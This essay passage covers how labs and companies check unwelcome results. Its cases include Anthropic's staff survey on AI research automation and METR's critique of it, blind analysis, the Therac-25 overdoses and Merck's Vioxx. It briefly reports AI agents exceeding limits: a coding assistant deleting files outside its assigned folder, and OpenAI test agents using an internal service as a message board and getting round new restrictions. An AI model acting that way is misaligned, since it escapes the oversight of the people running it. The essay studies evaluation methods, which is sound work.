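The one-sided follow-up corrects more mistakes than it leaves, but it turns an overcount of one into an undercount of one. With different error rates, the final count could be right by chance, but it could never rise above five, even if most of the eleven had misread the question.

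The eleven who answered no may all have meant what they said. People who imagine an easier threshold are more likely to answer yes, so they would probably be more common among the five who did. But imagining a harder threshold makes a no more likely, and someone might have taken "replacement" to mean a colleague who never needs help, although entry-level researchers often do. Anthropic had evidence that its staff were interpreting the question differently, which was a reason to check everybody.

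### METR's review

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, examined this survey closely in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It had access to some unpublished material, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. METR thought the selective follow-up could bias the result, because employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five people hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

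METR rated that problem as minor, but it considered the range of possible answers a significant problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was close to zero. The company wanted to conclude that the risk was very low, and a 40% chance of crossing the threshold would not support that.

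The survey's wording may also have influenced participants' answers. Anthropic named the survey after the level it was trying to rule in or out, and told participants their answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do. Questioning everyone twice would not have removed these problems, because they affected all 16 employees.

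One of the five did not answer directly in the follow-up either. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". If so, the person's answer is missing, and METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR suggested reporting that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

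METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. A flawed check can support a correct conclusion, so one has to judge the check separately.

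In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether the follow-up amounted to reminding people how important it was not to answer yes, and asked how many yeses would have forced Anthropic to act. Anthropic had set no number in advance and wrote only that it would broadly expect many yeses for a model that had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also argued that a 10% chance of crossing it should be enough to trigger the safeguards, but still thought the release decision was right.

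### The surveys and examples that followed

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a survey of 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of scaffolding work. This time Anthropic published the original answers without going back to question anyone, which was an improvement. But it said it suspected a "clarifying dialogue" would lower the numbers, as had happened with Opus 4.6. The earlier dialogue is weak evidence for that, since it could not have raised the number.

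Anthropic also wrote that the answers were consistent with the model not being a replacement. Mowshowitz objected that the company should have asked whether the answers were inconsistent with the model being one, and he thought they weren't. His objection is fair, because five doubtful answers out of 18 might be consistent with either conclusion, and if so, they give little support to the reassuring one.

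For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic searched 886 everyday sessions for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact. Anthropic gave more weight to examples like these, calling them a significant reason for its conclusion that the model could not replace its researchers. But a search for mistakes was bound to find some, and the number means little without knowing how often human researchers make similar ones. Anthropic partly balanced the list by describing a few other sessions chosen because their value was close to the median, and these were mostly successful.

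By July, the staff survey was no longer one of Anthropic's main grounds. The company based its decision about Claude Opus 5 on daily use of the model and on measures of how fast its own research was progressing. Daily use provides far more evidence than 16 questionnaires, but it doesn't record who changed their mind after a second conversation, so outsiders would find it harder to detect one-sided checks.

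### Rechecking both kinds of answer

Because there were only 16 people, Anthropic could have sent everyone a clearer description of the threshold and asked them to answer again in writing. This would have required eleven more messages and avoided the pressure of a conversation. If the company wanted to question only people with contradictory answers, it could have written down what counted as a contradiction and applied that rule to both yes and no answers.

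A lab usually has too many welcome results to check them all, but it can check a random sample. Suppose the developer of the coding assistant runs 2,040 tasks, and its checking program flags 40 in which the assistant deleted an outside file. Staff examine all 40 and find that ten were false alarms. If they stop there, they will report 30 failures. If they also examine a random 100 of the other 2,000 runs and find three deletions the program missed, that suggests about 60 missed deletions overall, and so about 90 failures. The estimate is rough, since three in 100 is compatible with anything from about 12 to 170 missed deletions, but it is much more informative than assuming there were none.

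Medical researchers learned this lesson from a method called discrepant analysis. To evaluate a new test for an infection, they compared it with an older one and used a third test only on the samples where the two disagreed. This could only raise the new test's measured accuracy, because nobody rechecked the samples where both tests might have been wrong. In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996), the statistician Alula Hadgu showed that the method made new tests look more accurate than they were.

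Anthropic has also shown how checking everything can work. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had run one test on different types of processor, which affected the scores. The test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a smaller one. Anthropic reran it on one type of processor for all recent models, not only those with surprising results. Every model first tested with the old set-up got a score similar to or higher than its published one. Anthropic also found that one published score, 16.53, should have been 22.33. Both errors had made models look less capable, so a lab that checked only alarming scores might have missed them. But by then Anthropic no longer relied on the test for decisions about its thresholds, which made the corrections easier to accept.

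### Fixing the number of checks beforehand

A lab can also decide in advance how many checks each kind of result will get. A limit of five, for example, prevents a sixth or seventh attempt to explain a result away. But if each check has a 20% false-alarm rate, an analyst who stops at the first explanation will still dismiss a real effect 67% of the time. It helps to complete all five checks and to remember that, on average, one of them will wrongly flag a real effect as an artefact, so a single hit is weak evidence against the result. Staff can still follow up later ideas if they label them as additions to the plan.

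Evidence for this remedy comes mostly from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Afterwards, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Ordinary care and other conditions also changed over this period, so registration may not explain the whole difference. Registration also restricts the choice of outcome rather than the number of checks, but limiting either one limits how long a researcher can keep looking for a preferred answer.

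### Blind analysis

Physicists have a stricter method called blind analysis, in which they hide the final result until they have settled how to process the data, which data to exclude and which errors to correct. One technique is to add a secret number to every measurement. The analysts can still see whether the data are noisy or two instruments disagree, but they don't know whether a correction moves the result towards the value they expect. When they have finished, they learn the number and subtract it. Frank Dunnington used blind analysis in the 1930s, when he measured a property of the electron without knowing the exact size of one angle in his apparatus until he had completed the rest of the analysis.

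MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended blind analysis to other sciences in 2015. The best numerical evidence for hiding information from judges comes from medicine. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) collected 21 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. On average, those who knew exaggerated the benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. Many of these outcomes required subjective judgment, as do many decisions about whether an AI agent meant to evade a restriction.

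An AI lab could remove the model's name from transcripts before staff grade them, and mix in transcripts from older models. The graders would then not know whether a severe grade might delay a release. They may still recognise a model by its style, so the lab should ask them to guess which model they are grading, and treat the blinding as failed if they usually guess correctly.

The lab could also plant results whose cause it already knows. It might alter a copy of the coding assistant so that it really deletes outside files, mix the logs in with ordinary ones, and see how often analysts blame the test. This would measure the false-explanation rate, which the earlier calculation assumed to be 20%. The LIGO and Virgo teams, which search for gravitational waves, have been tested in a similar way. In September 2010 they detected a convincing signal and spent about six months analysing it and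 preparing a paper before learning that a few colleagues had secretly inserted it.

The method can take a lot of time, as those six months show. Somebody also has to guard the hidden information, and while the result is hidden, analysts can't notice an absurd final number, which is often the first sign of a mistake. If they find a mistake after revealing the result, they have to choose between publishing a number they know is wrong and correcting it when they can see the correction's effect. The usual compromise is to publish both versions and explain the change.

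Blind analysis is also too slow for an emergency. The OpenAI staff who received an alert on 27 June 2026 could not have spent weeks grading anonymous logs while agents used an internal service as a message board. They could have stopped the test that day, because stopping it required only a reasonable suspicion and was reversible. The slower methods suit the decision to restart, which depends on whether the lab has correctly identified what went wrong.

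## Testing the explanation that leaves the claim intact

If a lab's checks find no artefact, it still has to work out what caused the unexpected result, and it should test any reassuring explanation before relying on it.

Suppose the developer has confirmed that the coding assistant deleted a file in the "contracts" folder while tidying "invoices". Staff suspect that a shortcut made the two folders look like one, in which case the assistant kept to the user's limit as far as it could tell. The alarming alternative is that it deletes duplicate files wherever it finds them.

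The developer should write down both explanations and list what only the reassuring one predicts. Both predict that the assistant will sometimes delete the file again if staff replay the session, so reproducing the deletion favours neither. Their predictions differ about what will happen if staff remove only the shortcut. Staff can test this by resampling, which means re-running the model from a chosen point in the recorded session after changing the evidence it sees, as Anthropic did after its 2026 security incidents.

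The test also has to be large enough. Suppose the assistant deletes the file in 10% of ordinary replays. If the shortcut has nothing to do with it, 20 replays without the shortcut would still produce no deletions about 12% of the time, so seeing none would favour the shortcut explanation by only about eight to one. With 50 replays, that chance falls to 0.5%, and the ratio rises to about 190 to one. The developer should fix the number of replays beforehand, as it would the number of checks for artefacts, and write down what it will do if the file disappears again.

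Meanwhile, the developer should block the assistant from deleting anything outside its assigned folder, because this protects users whichever explanation is right. Removing shortcuts from users' folders would protect them only if the reassuring explanation is true, which nobody knows yet.

### The Therac-25 and the faulty switch

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government-owned company, installed five in the US and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

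To make X-rays, the Therac-25 needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one it used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment for each mode into the beam's path. For X-rays, this included a metal filter that absorbed much of the energy. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in place, it could deliver a lethal dose in under a second. AECL's previous model had separate hardware circuits to prevent this, but for the Therac-25 the company relied mostly on software.

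AECL believed that an overdose was practically impossible before anyone reported one. In its March 1983 safety analysis, it left out programming errors because it assumed that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. One operator later testified that she understood from her training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that she could hardly overdose a patient.

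On 3 June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without first spreading it out, and three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not. He later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

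In July, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was standard practice because the machine often stopped for trivial reasons. It stopped five times in all and displayed "no dose" each time. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

AECL could not reproduce this failure. It suspected that one of the three small switches that indicated where the turntable was had failed briefly. Its engineers wired in the false signal that such a fault would produce and found that it could prevent the computer from determining the turntable's position. The test exposed a real weakness in the design, but it did not show that a switch had actually failed, and AECL's tests of the switch itself were "inconclusive".

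AECL improved the switch system and told hospitals that its analysis indicated an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold. It conceded to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause".

AECL may have meant that only the switch system was 100,000 times better, but hospital staff took the figure to apply to all overdoses. That broader reading is hard to believe, because fixing the switch would leave other causes of overdose in place. If switch failures had accounted for 90% of overdose risk, a perfect switch would have made overdoses only ten times rarer. A 100,000-fold improvement would require at least 99.999% of the risk to have come from the switch.

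AECL also withdrew a protective measure based on its explanation. After the Hamilton accident, it had asked users to check the turntable's position by eye before each treatment, but it told them to return to normal procedures once it had modified the machines. A consultant to the clinic, Canada's radiation regulator and the clinic's lawyer all asked for an independent sensor on the turntable. AECL did not announce one until February 1987. The regulator also wanted certain dose faults to end the treatment. AECL instead let operators continue after a fault up to three times, down from five.

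The hospital in Yakima, Washington, already had the modified switches when a patient there developed striped red marks in December 1985. If a faulty switch had caused the earlier overdose, the modified machine should not have produced another, so this report was a chance to test AECL's explanation. Hospital staff looked for other causes and X-rayed the patient's heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes.

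AECL replied in February 1986 that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the damage. It gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The hospital's physicist later wrote that staff had not believed there was an overdose because of the new safety devices and the claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude. AECL had never confirmed its explanation of the earlier accident, yet that explanation became a reason to dismiss this one.

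### How a hospital reproduced the fault

In March 1986 an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. He died five months later.

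Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine without reproducing the malfunction. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and AECL suggested that an electrical fault might have given the man a shock. An independent engineering firm tested this reassuring explanation, found no such fault, and concluded that the machine did not appear capable of shocking anyone.

This result should have made everyone take the possibility of an overdose more seriously, since something had clearly injured the patient. But the hospital also checked the machine's calibration, found it satisfactory, and resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator corrected the same typing mistake while treating another man. Malfunction 54 appeared again, and the man died within three weeks.

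The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service immediately. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and she and Hager repeated it until the message appeared. They found that it depended on how quickly she edited the prescription. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it the next day until Hager told him to type fast. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads on its own machine.

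The engineers' failure to reproduce the fault during a day of tests in March was weak evidence that the machine was safe, because an experienced operator was more likely to trigger the fault than someone working carefully through a list of tests. The machine's display was also misleading, because the instruments that measured the dose could not handle such an intense beam and registered a low dose. The first Tyler patient had probably received between 90 and 140 times his prescribed dose.

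The software error depended on timing. After the operator entered a prescription, the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If she changed the mode during that time, one part of the program moved the turntable to the new position, but another part kept the beam settings for the old mode. A patient could then receive an X-ray-strength beam without the equipment that made it safe.

The previous model, the Therac-20, contained the same error. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students began using the machine, and traced this to the unusual ways the students edited. The error was only a nuisance there because a separate circuit stopped the beam from turning on. That circuit protected patients for years although nobody knew about the error.

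In September 1986 AECL told the FDA that its planned changes would improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". AECL had not yet installed them when the Yakima machine overdosed a second patient in January 1987, because of a different error. The program skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in a position meant only for aligning the patient.

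The FDA and Canadian regulators then had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. AECL added hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software. AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the second Yakima overdose.

Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton accident too, and an FDA official suspected it was the same error as at Yakima, but nobody can now be sure. Leveson and Turner point out that engineers can always blame a software error on a brief hardware failure unless they have a record of the signals that passed between the software and the hardware. AECL's machine kept no such record, so AECL could not have used its data to refute the explanation it had chosen.

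### Why AECL was wrong for so long

Ordinary error explains the switch diagnosis fairly well. AECL's safety analysis, done two years before the first accident, had left out software errors, and many engineers at the time shared the company's confidence in software. Engineers with that confidence would naturally look for a broken part.

Ordinary error is a weaker explanation for what AECL said about earlier accidents. AECL had investigated the Hamilton overdose, so its letter to Yakima was misleading. Hager said that AECL staff, including the quality assurance manager, told him in March 1986 that they knew of no overdoses. But according to Still's account, the company had received notice of the Marietta patient's lawsuit in November 1985.

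Concealment would explain these denials, and some other evidence also suggests it. AECL's 1985 letter to US hospitals about the turntable did not mention an injury. In *Fatal Dose*, Still recalls that after he told colleagues about the anomaly, AECL telephoned and warned him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. Still is the only source for this. But AECL's representative later told users that it had no policy to "keep things quiet" and did not want to spread rumours.

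But AECL also had no system for following up accident reports, so the technical support supervisor who wrote to Yakima may not have known about Hamilton. If Hager's recollection is right, that excuse is weaker for a quality assurance manager. The surviving letters show what the company knew as an organisation, but not what each writer knew. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. She and Turner could not get detailed information about AECL's management or quality control.

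Commitment pressure and commercial interest could each have made the denials easier to repeat, and the evidence doesn't separate their effects. AECL accepted that the overdoses were real within days of Hager's demonstration, but by then any hospital with a Therac-25 could repeat the demonstration, so even a company that wanted to hide the fault would have had to admit it. The best-supported account is that AECL's overconfidence produced the wrong diagnosis, and that poor communication, concealment or both kept hospitals from correcting it.

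### Vioxx and naproxen

Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in 1999. Older painkillers can cause ulcers and bleeding, and Merck hoped to prove that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. In its VIGOR trial, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either a high dose of Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen, for a median of nine months. Such stomach problems were 54% less common on Vioxx.

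Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Merck's Promotion Of Its Arthritis Drug Rofecoxib (VIOXX) Crosses Legal Lines* (2001) reports 20 heart attacks among 4,047 patients on Vioxx and 4 among 4,029 on naproxen. If the two drugs carried the same risk, chance would produce a split this unfavourable to Vioxx less than once in 1,000 such trials.

Merck also counted all serious events caused by blood clots, including strokes. *VIOXX Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research Study (VIGOR)* (2001), the company's briefing for the FDA's outside advisers, reported 1.67 of these per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.70 on naproxen. Merck described this as a 58% lower risk on naproxen, which is equivalent to a 139% higher risk on Vioxx.

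In the briefing, Merck set out two possible explanations, and the biology allowed either. Naproxen makes platelets, the blood cells that start clots, less likely to stick together, much as aspirin does. Vioxx doesn't, so naproxen might have prevented heart attacks that Vioxx merely failed to prevent. But Vioxx blocks an enzyme that helps the body to make a natural anti-clotting substance, so it might also have caused heart attacks. Both could be true:

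| Comparison | If naproxen protects and Vioxx is harmless | If Vioxx causes harm and naproxen does nothing | If both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx and naproxen | More heart attacks on Vioxx | More on Vioxx | More on Vioxx |
| Vioxx and placebo | No difference | More on Vioxx | More on Vioxx |
| Naproxen and placebo | Fewer on naproxen | No difference | Fewer on naproxen |

VIGOR covered only the first row, where all the predictions are the same. Evidence that naproxen protects the heart would not rule out harm from Vioxx, because both effects could be real. The most important comparison was between Vioxx and placebo. VIGOR had no placebo group because patients with rheumatoid arthritis could not reasonably go without pain relief for months, as the FDA's Sandra Kweder explained in testimony printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004).

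The size of the difference also made Merck's explanation harder to accept. To account for all of it, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks. But the estimate is rough because there were so few cases, and the data were also compatible with a protective effect of about 40%.

### The evidence Merck had

Merck did look for evidence in other trials. It compared Vioxx with placebo and with painkillers other than naproxen in eight trials involving 5,435 people with osteoarthritis, and with placebo in two unfinished trials involving about 2,000 people with early Alzheimer's disease. None of these comparisons showed a significant difference in clots. Merck also noted that patients on naproxen in VIGOR had more nosebleeds and bruises, which fits an effect on clotting. It concluded that "the totality of the data" supported a protective effect of naproxen.

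This was a much better attempt than AECL's, because Merck had named the alarming explanation and looked at roughly the right data. But the placebo comparisons were probably too small. Suppose 1,000 people take Vioxx and 1,000 take placebo for a year, the placebo group has 0.7 clots per 100 patient-years, and Vioxx doubles the rate. There would be about 14 clots on Vioxx and seven on placebo, and the trial would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. To have an 80% chance, Merck would have needed roughly 6,500 patient-years across both groups, such as 3,250 people followed for two years.

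The comparisons with other painkillers had another weakness, since they were reassuring only if those drugs were harmless to the heart. After Vioxx left the market, FDA staff recommended long-term trials of the older painkillers to find out whether they also raised the risk of heart problems.

Worst Pills, Best Pills reported that an FDA medical officer who reviewed VIGOR thought Merck's explanation could not be ruled out, but that several lines of evidence suggested it was not the only one. That was probably the fairest reading in early 2001.

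### What Merck told doctors

Merck announced the VIGOR results in March 2000 and attributed the difference in heart attacks to naproxen. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005) directly quotes the company's later instructions to its sales staff. It is a memo to fellow Democrats by Congressman Henry Waxman, a critic of Merck, who selected the material from about 20,000 pages of company documents.

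In April 2000 Merck gave its representatives a "Cardiovascular Card" to show to doctors who asked about heart attacks. The card left out the VIGOR trial and used data from trials Merck had run before Vioxx was approved. Fewer than 300 patients in those earlier trials had taken the VIGOR dose for more than six months, compared with about 4,000 in VIGOR.

In May 2001 Merck told representatives to quote the card's figures for deaths from heart and circulatory disease: 0.1 on Vioxx, 0.8 on other anti-inflammatory painkillers and 0 on placebo. The Vioxx figure was slightly higher than the placebo figure, but the card didn't give the number of deaths, and both figures probably rest on very few. Elsewhere, the card listed a heart attack rate on Vioxx that was less than half the placebo rate. In at least one letter to a doctor, Merck reproduced the table of deaths without the placebo column.

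In February 2001 the FDA's advisers concluded that doctors should know about the heart findings in VIGOR. The next day Merck told its representatives not to bring up the study. If a doctor asked about it, they were to reply, "I cannot discuss the study with you," and suggest sending the company a written question. In May Merck issued a press release headed "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety Profile of Vioxx".

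In a September 2001 warning letter, the FDA called that heading "simply incomprehensible" in view of VIGOR and accused Merck of minimising the heart findings. It wrote that "the situation is not at all clear" on whether naproxen explained them, and that no adequate, well-controlled studies supported that claim, according to California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about ‘Misleading’ Arthritis Drug Ads*. The FDA was objecting to Merck's certainty, without claiming to have shown that Vioxx caused heart attacks.

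### The withdrawal and the later analyses

The decisive result came from a trial that Merck had begun for another purpose, to see whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. The trial started enrolling patients in 2000 and gave 2,600 people either placebo or half the dose used in VIGOR. After 18 months, patients on Vioxx began to have more heart attacks and strokes than those on placebo. Merck informed the FDA in late September 2004 and withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September, four and a half years after announcing the VIGOR results.

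Other researchers then asked whether Merck could have known sooner. In December 2004 Peter Jüni and colleagues published a cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in the order their results became available. Its pooled results up to the end of 2000 already showed heart attacks to be more than twice as common on Vioxx as in the comparison groups. Jüni's team found little sign that the increase depended on whether the comparison group took placebo, naproxen or another painkiller. But VIGOR supplied nearly half of the heart attacks, so the overall figure relied heavily on its disputed comparison with naproxen.

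Joseph Ross and colleagues avoided this problem in 2009 by pooling only Merck's placebo-controlled trials. They found that by June 2001 the risk of a clot-related event or death was about 35% higher on Vioxx than on placebo, at the edge of conventional statistical significance. If that is right, the placebo comparison offered a warning, though not yet clear proof, three years before the drug was withdrawn.

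David Graham, an FDA scientist who criticised his own agency at the Senate hearing, estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks or sudden cardiac deaths in the US. The figure is uncertain because he assumed that ordinary users faced the same increase in risk as people in Merck's trials, but the harm would be very large even if the true number were much lower.

### Merck's defence

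Merck had reasonable points in its favour. Its chief executive Raymond Gilmartin said in PBS's *Merck CEO Ray Gilmartin* that the company issued a press release and notified the FDA as soon as it had the heart results. When Merck withdrew the drug, it said that earlier trials had shown no increased risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen, and that it had begun long-term trials to learn more. Even before VIGOR, it had arranged for independent experts to review possible clots throughout its research on the drug.

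Merck did not invent the naproxen explanation to get out of trouble, because someone had expected a difference in heart attacks before there was any result to explain. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist who testified against the company's handling of the drug, cites a 1996 letter about plans for a large trial. The letter's title refers to the "anticipated consequences" of older painkillers' effects on platelets.

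The FDA saw much of the same evidence and left Vioxx on sale. In April 2002 it approved a new label that described the heart findings and advised against long-term use of the VIGOR dose. The label also included placebo-controlled data from the Alzheimer's research, which showed no increased risk at 14 months.

Taking Vioxx off the market would also have had a downside, because some patients would have returned to drugs that were harder on the stomach. Based on VIGOR's percentages, there were about 21 fewer serious stomach complications on Vioxx, but 16 more heart attacks. In 2000, it would have been sensible to warn doctors prominently and discourage high doses, especially for patients already at risk of heart disease. Patients who had bleeding ulcers could still have chosen Vioxx.

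None of this justifies Merck's marketing. A company can reasonably believe that naproxen explains its result, but it should tell doctors that the explanation is unproven. Psaty also argued that Merck should have run large, long-term trials sooner. In October 2001, 19 months after Merck announced the VIGOR results, Pink Sheet's *Merck Vioxx Warning Letter Could Be Incentive For Large Cardio Safety Study* still treated such a study as something the FDA's letter might encourage.

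### Why Merck preferred the naproxen explanation

Commercial interest fits Merck's marketing of Vioxx best. The drug earned $2.5 billion in 2003, and in 2000 Merck had offered sales staff $2,000 bonuses for reaching market-share targets. Merck discussed both explanations in its briefing for the FDA's advisers, who could check the data, but mostly avoided the subject with doctors, whose prescriptions produced its income.

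Concealment explains only part of the record. Merck published the heart results, so it didn't hide the anomaly, but it told its representatives not to discuss it. The documents Waxman collected are strong evidence of that instruction, and they rule out the possibility that head office hadn't heard about the problem.

The documents are less helpful about Merck's scientists. They may have honestly overestimated the evidence from several small trials. Commitment pressure may also have contributed, particularly after March 2000, when the naproxen explanation became a public claim. Detecting that would require knowing how the scientists weighed the evidence before the announcement and whether they became less willing to doubt the explanation afterwards. The briefing dates from nearly a year later, so it can't show any such change.

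### Signs an outsider can look for

A company may announce a cause that it has never reproduced. An outsider can ask whether its staff have made the fault appear and disappear by changing one thing, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated this. AECL could not have answered either question well about the switch. But some real causes are hard to reproduce. Investigators could not recreate the second Yakima overdose, and identified the error by examining the software. A company that cannot reproduce a fault should say it only suspects the cause, and keep safeguards that would work even if that suspicion is wrong.

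It is also a warning sign when the company or its critics have named a test that would settle the matter and nobody has run it. If the company says existing data are already enough to settle it, an outsider can ask how large an effect could have gone undetected in those data. For Merck's Alzheimer's trials in early 2001, the answer might have been that they could easily have failed to detect a doubling of the risk.

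Outsiders should also compare what a company tells different audiences. AECL and Merck both gave their more cautious account to the people best able to challenge it. AECL told the FDA that it could only suspect a cause, but told hospitals about a 100,000-fold improvement. Merck gave the FDA's advisers two explanations but gave the public only one.

It is also worth checking when a company lifts its precautions. AECL ended the visual checks once it had fitted new switches, although it had not shown that the old ones were to blame. In July 2026, OpenAI also restarted its agent tests too early, since the agents soon got round the new restrictions.

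## Choosing who investigates

A hospital physicist and an operator reproduced the Therac-25's typing fault after the manufacturer's engineers had tried for a day and failed. Neither of them had promised that the machine was safe, which may have made it easier for them to believe that it wasn't. But the operator had also been at the keyboard during both accidents, so she knew something the engineers did not. People who had no part in a claim usually know less about the system, so a lab that wants an independent investigator usually has to accept one with less knowledge of it.

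### Bad loans under new managers

When a borrower gets into trouble, a bank can set aside a provision for the expected loss and later write the loan off. Both steps amount to admitting that somebody lent badly. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years to see whether new senior managers made these admissions more readily. Executive turnover predicted both provisions and write-offs, but neither predicted turnover, so banks are unlikely to have simply been dismissing executives whose loans had failed.

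Escalation of commitment would explain this, since newcomers have no earlier decision to defend. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, point out that rational managers with different opinions would produce the same pattern. An executive who always thought well of a borrower needs more bad news to give up on the loan than a successor who never did. New executives also have a selfish reason to declare losses early, because their predecessors will get the blame, so they may be biased in the opposite direction.

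*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) gives more detailed evidence from a multinational bank in Argentina. The bank's loan officers rated each borrower's risk every month, from 1 (safest) to 5, and its policy recommended giving each borrower a new officer after three years. At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, the ratings did little to predict default. Firms rated 2 defaulted no more often than firms rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings of the same firms. At the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, the difference in default rates was 28 percentage points.

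This improvement came before the handover, and also appeared where the officer ended up keeping the borrower, so a newcomer's fresh perspective can't explain it. The officers apparently knew the bad news, or could have found it, but did not report it until a successor might expose it. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed 15% fewer firms, but the damage to their careers was two to four times greater if a successor revealed the problem. Successors faced no such penalty for reporting bad news in their first six months. They don't seem to have invented bad news, since their ratings predicted defaults about as well as those of the officers they replaced.

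This looks more like career interest than commitment pressure. It suggests that a lab could get more honest reports from its original team by announcing that someone else will re-examine the work. But the loan officers had good reason to expect a successor, so an occasional spot check might have less effect.

The direct evidence for dividing responsibility this way is more limited. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tried it in a working organisation and found only "conditional support" for giving later decisions to someone who had not made the first one.

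### Working for one side

An outsider may still favour whoever hired them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems with no clear answer under the rules. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21% (p = 0.037).

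The difference is modest, but the prompt was also mild, because the cases were hypothetical and nobody would ask the auditors to justify their answers. The auditors also had reasons to be wary of bias, since all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

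In a second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first reported publicly on the value of a company for sale. They then gave a private estimate that only the experimenters would see, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on. The bonus gave agents a reason to stop any deliberate exaggeration, but the sellers' agents still privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, although those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

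Some agents earned more if their client did well and others got a fixed fee, but this made no detectable difference to their private estimates. With only 56 agents, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the agents on a fixed fee had no financial reason to favour their clients, so refusing a performance bonus, or any fee at all, may not make an investigator neutral. In a third experiment, agents who never met their clients seemed less biased than those who did, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.11).

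Every agent had reported publicly for one side before giving a private estimate, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the earlier statement. An employee who has publicly defended a lab's claim is exposed to both effects. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, so asking such an employee to try harder to be fair may not help.

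### Data monitoring committees

To keep some decisions from the people with the most at stake, many large drug trials have a data monitoring committee, usually made up of several doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. Its members don't run the trial or work for the company sponsoring it, although the sponsor commonly appoints and pays them.

At intervals during the trial, a separate statistician shows the committee how patients on each treatment are doing. The sponsor and the trial's doctors normally don't see these comparisons, so they can't adjust the trial to suit the results. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is causing harm, has already proved beneficial or has little chance of doing so. It can also recommend changes, such as dropping the highest dose. The sponsor usually makes the final decision, but would struggle to justify overruling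 a safety warning.

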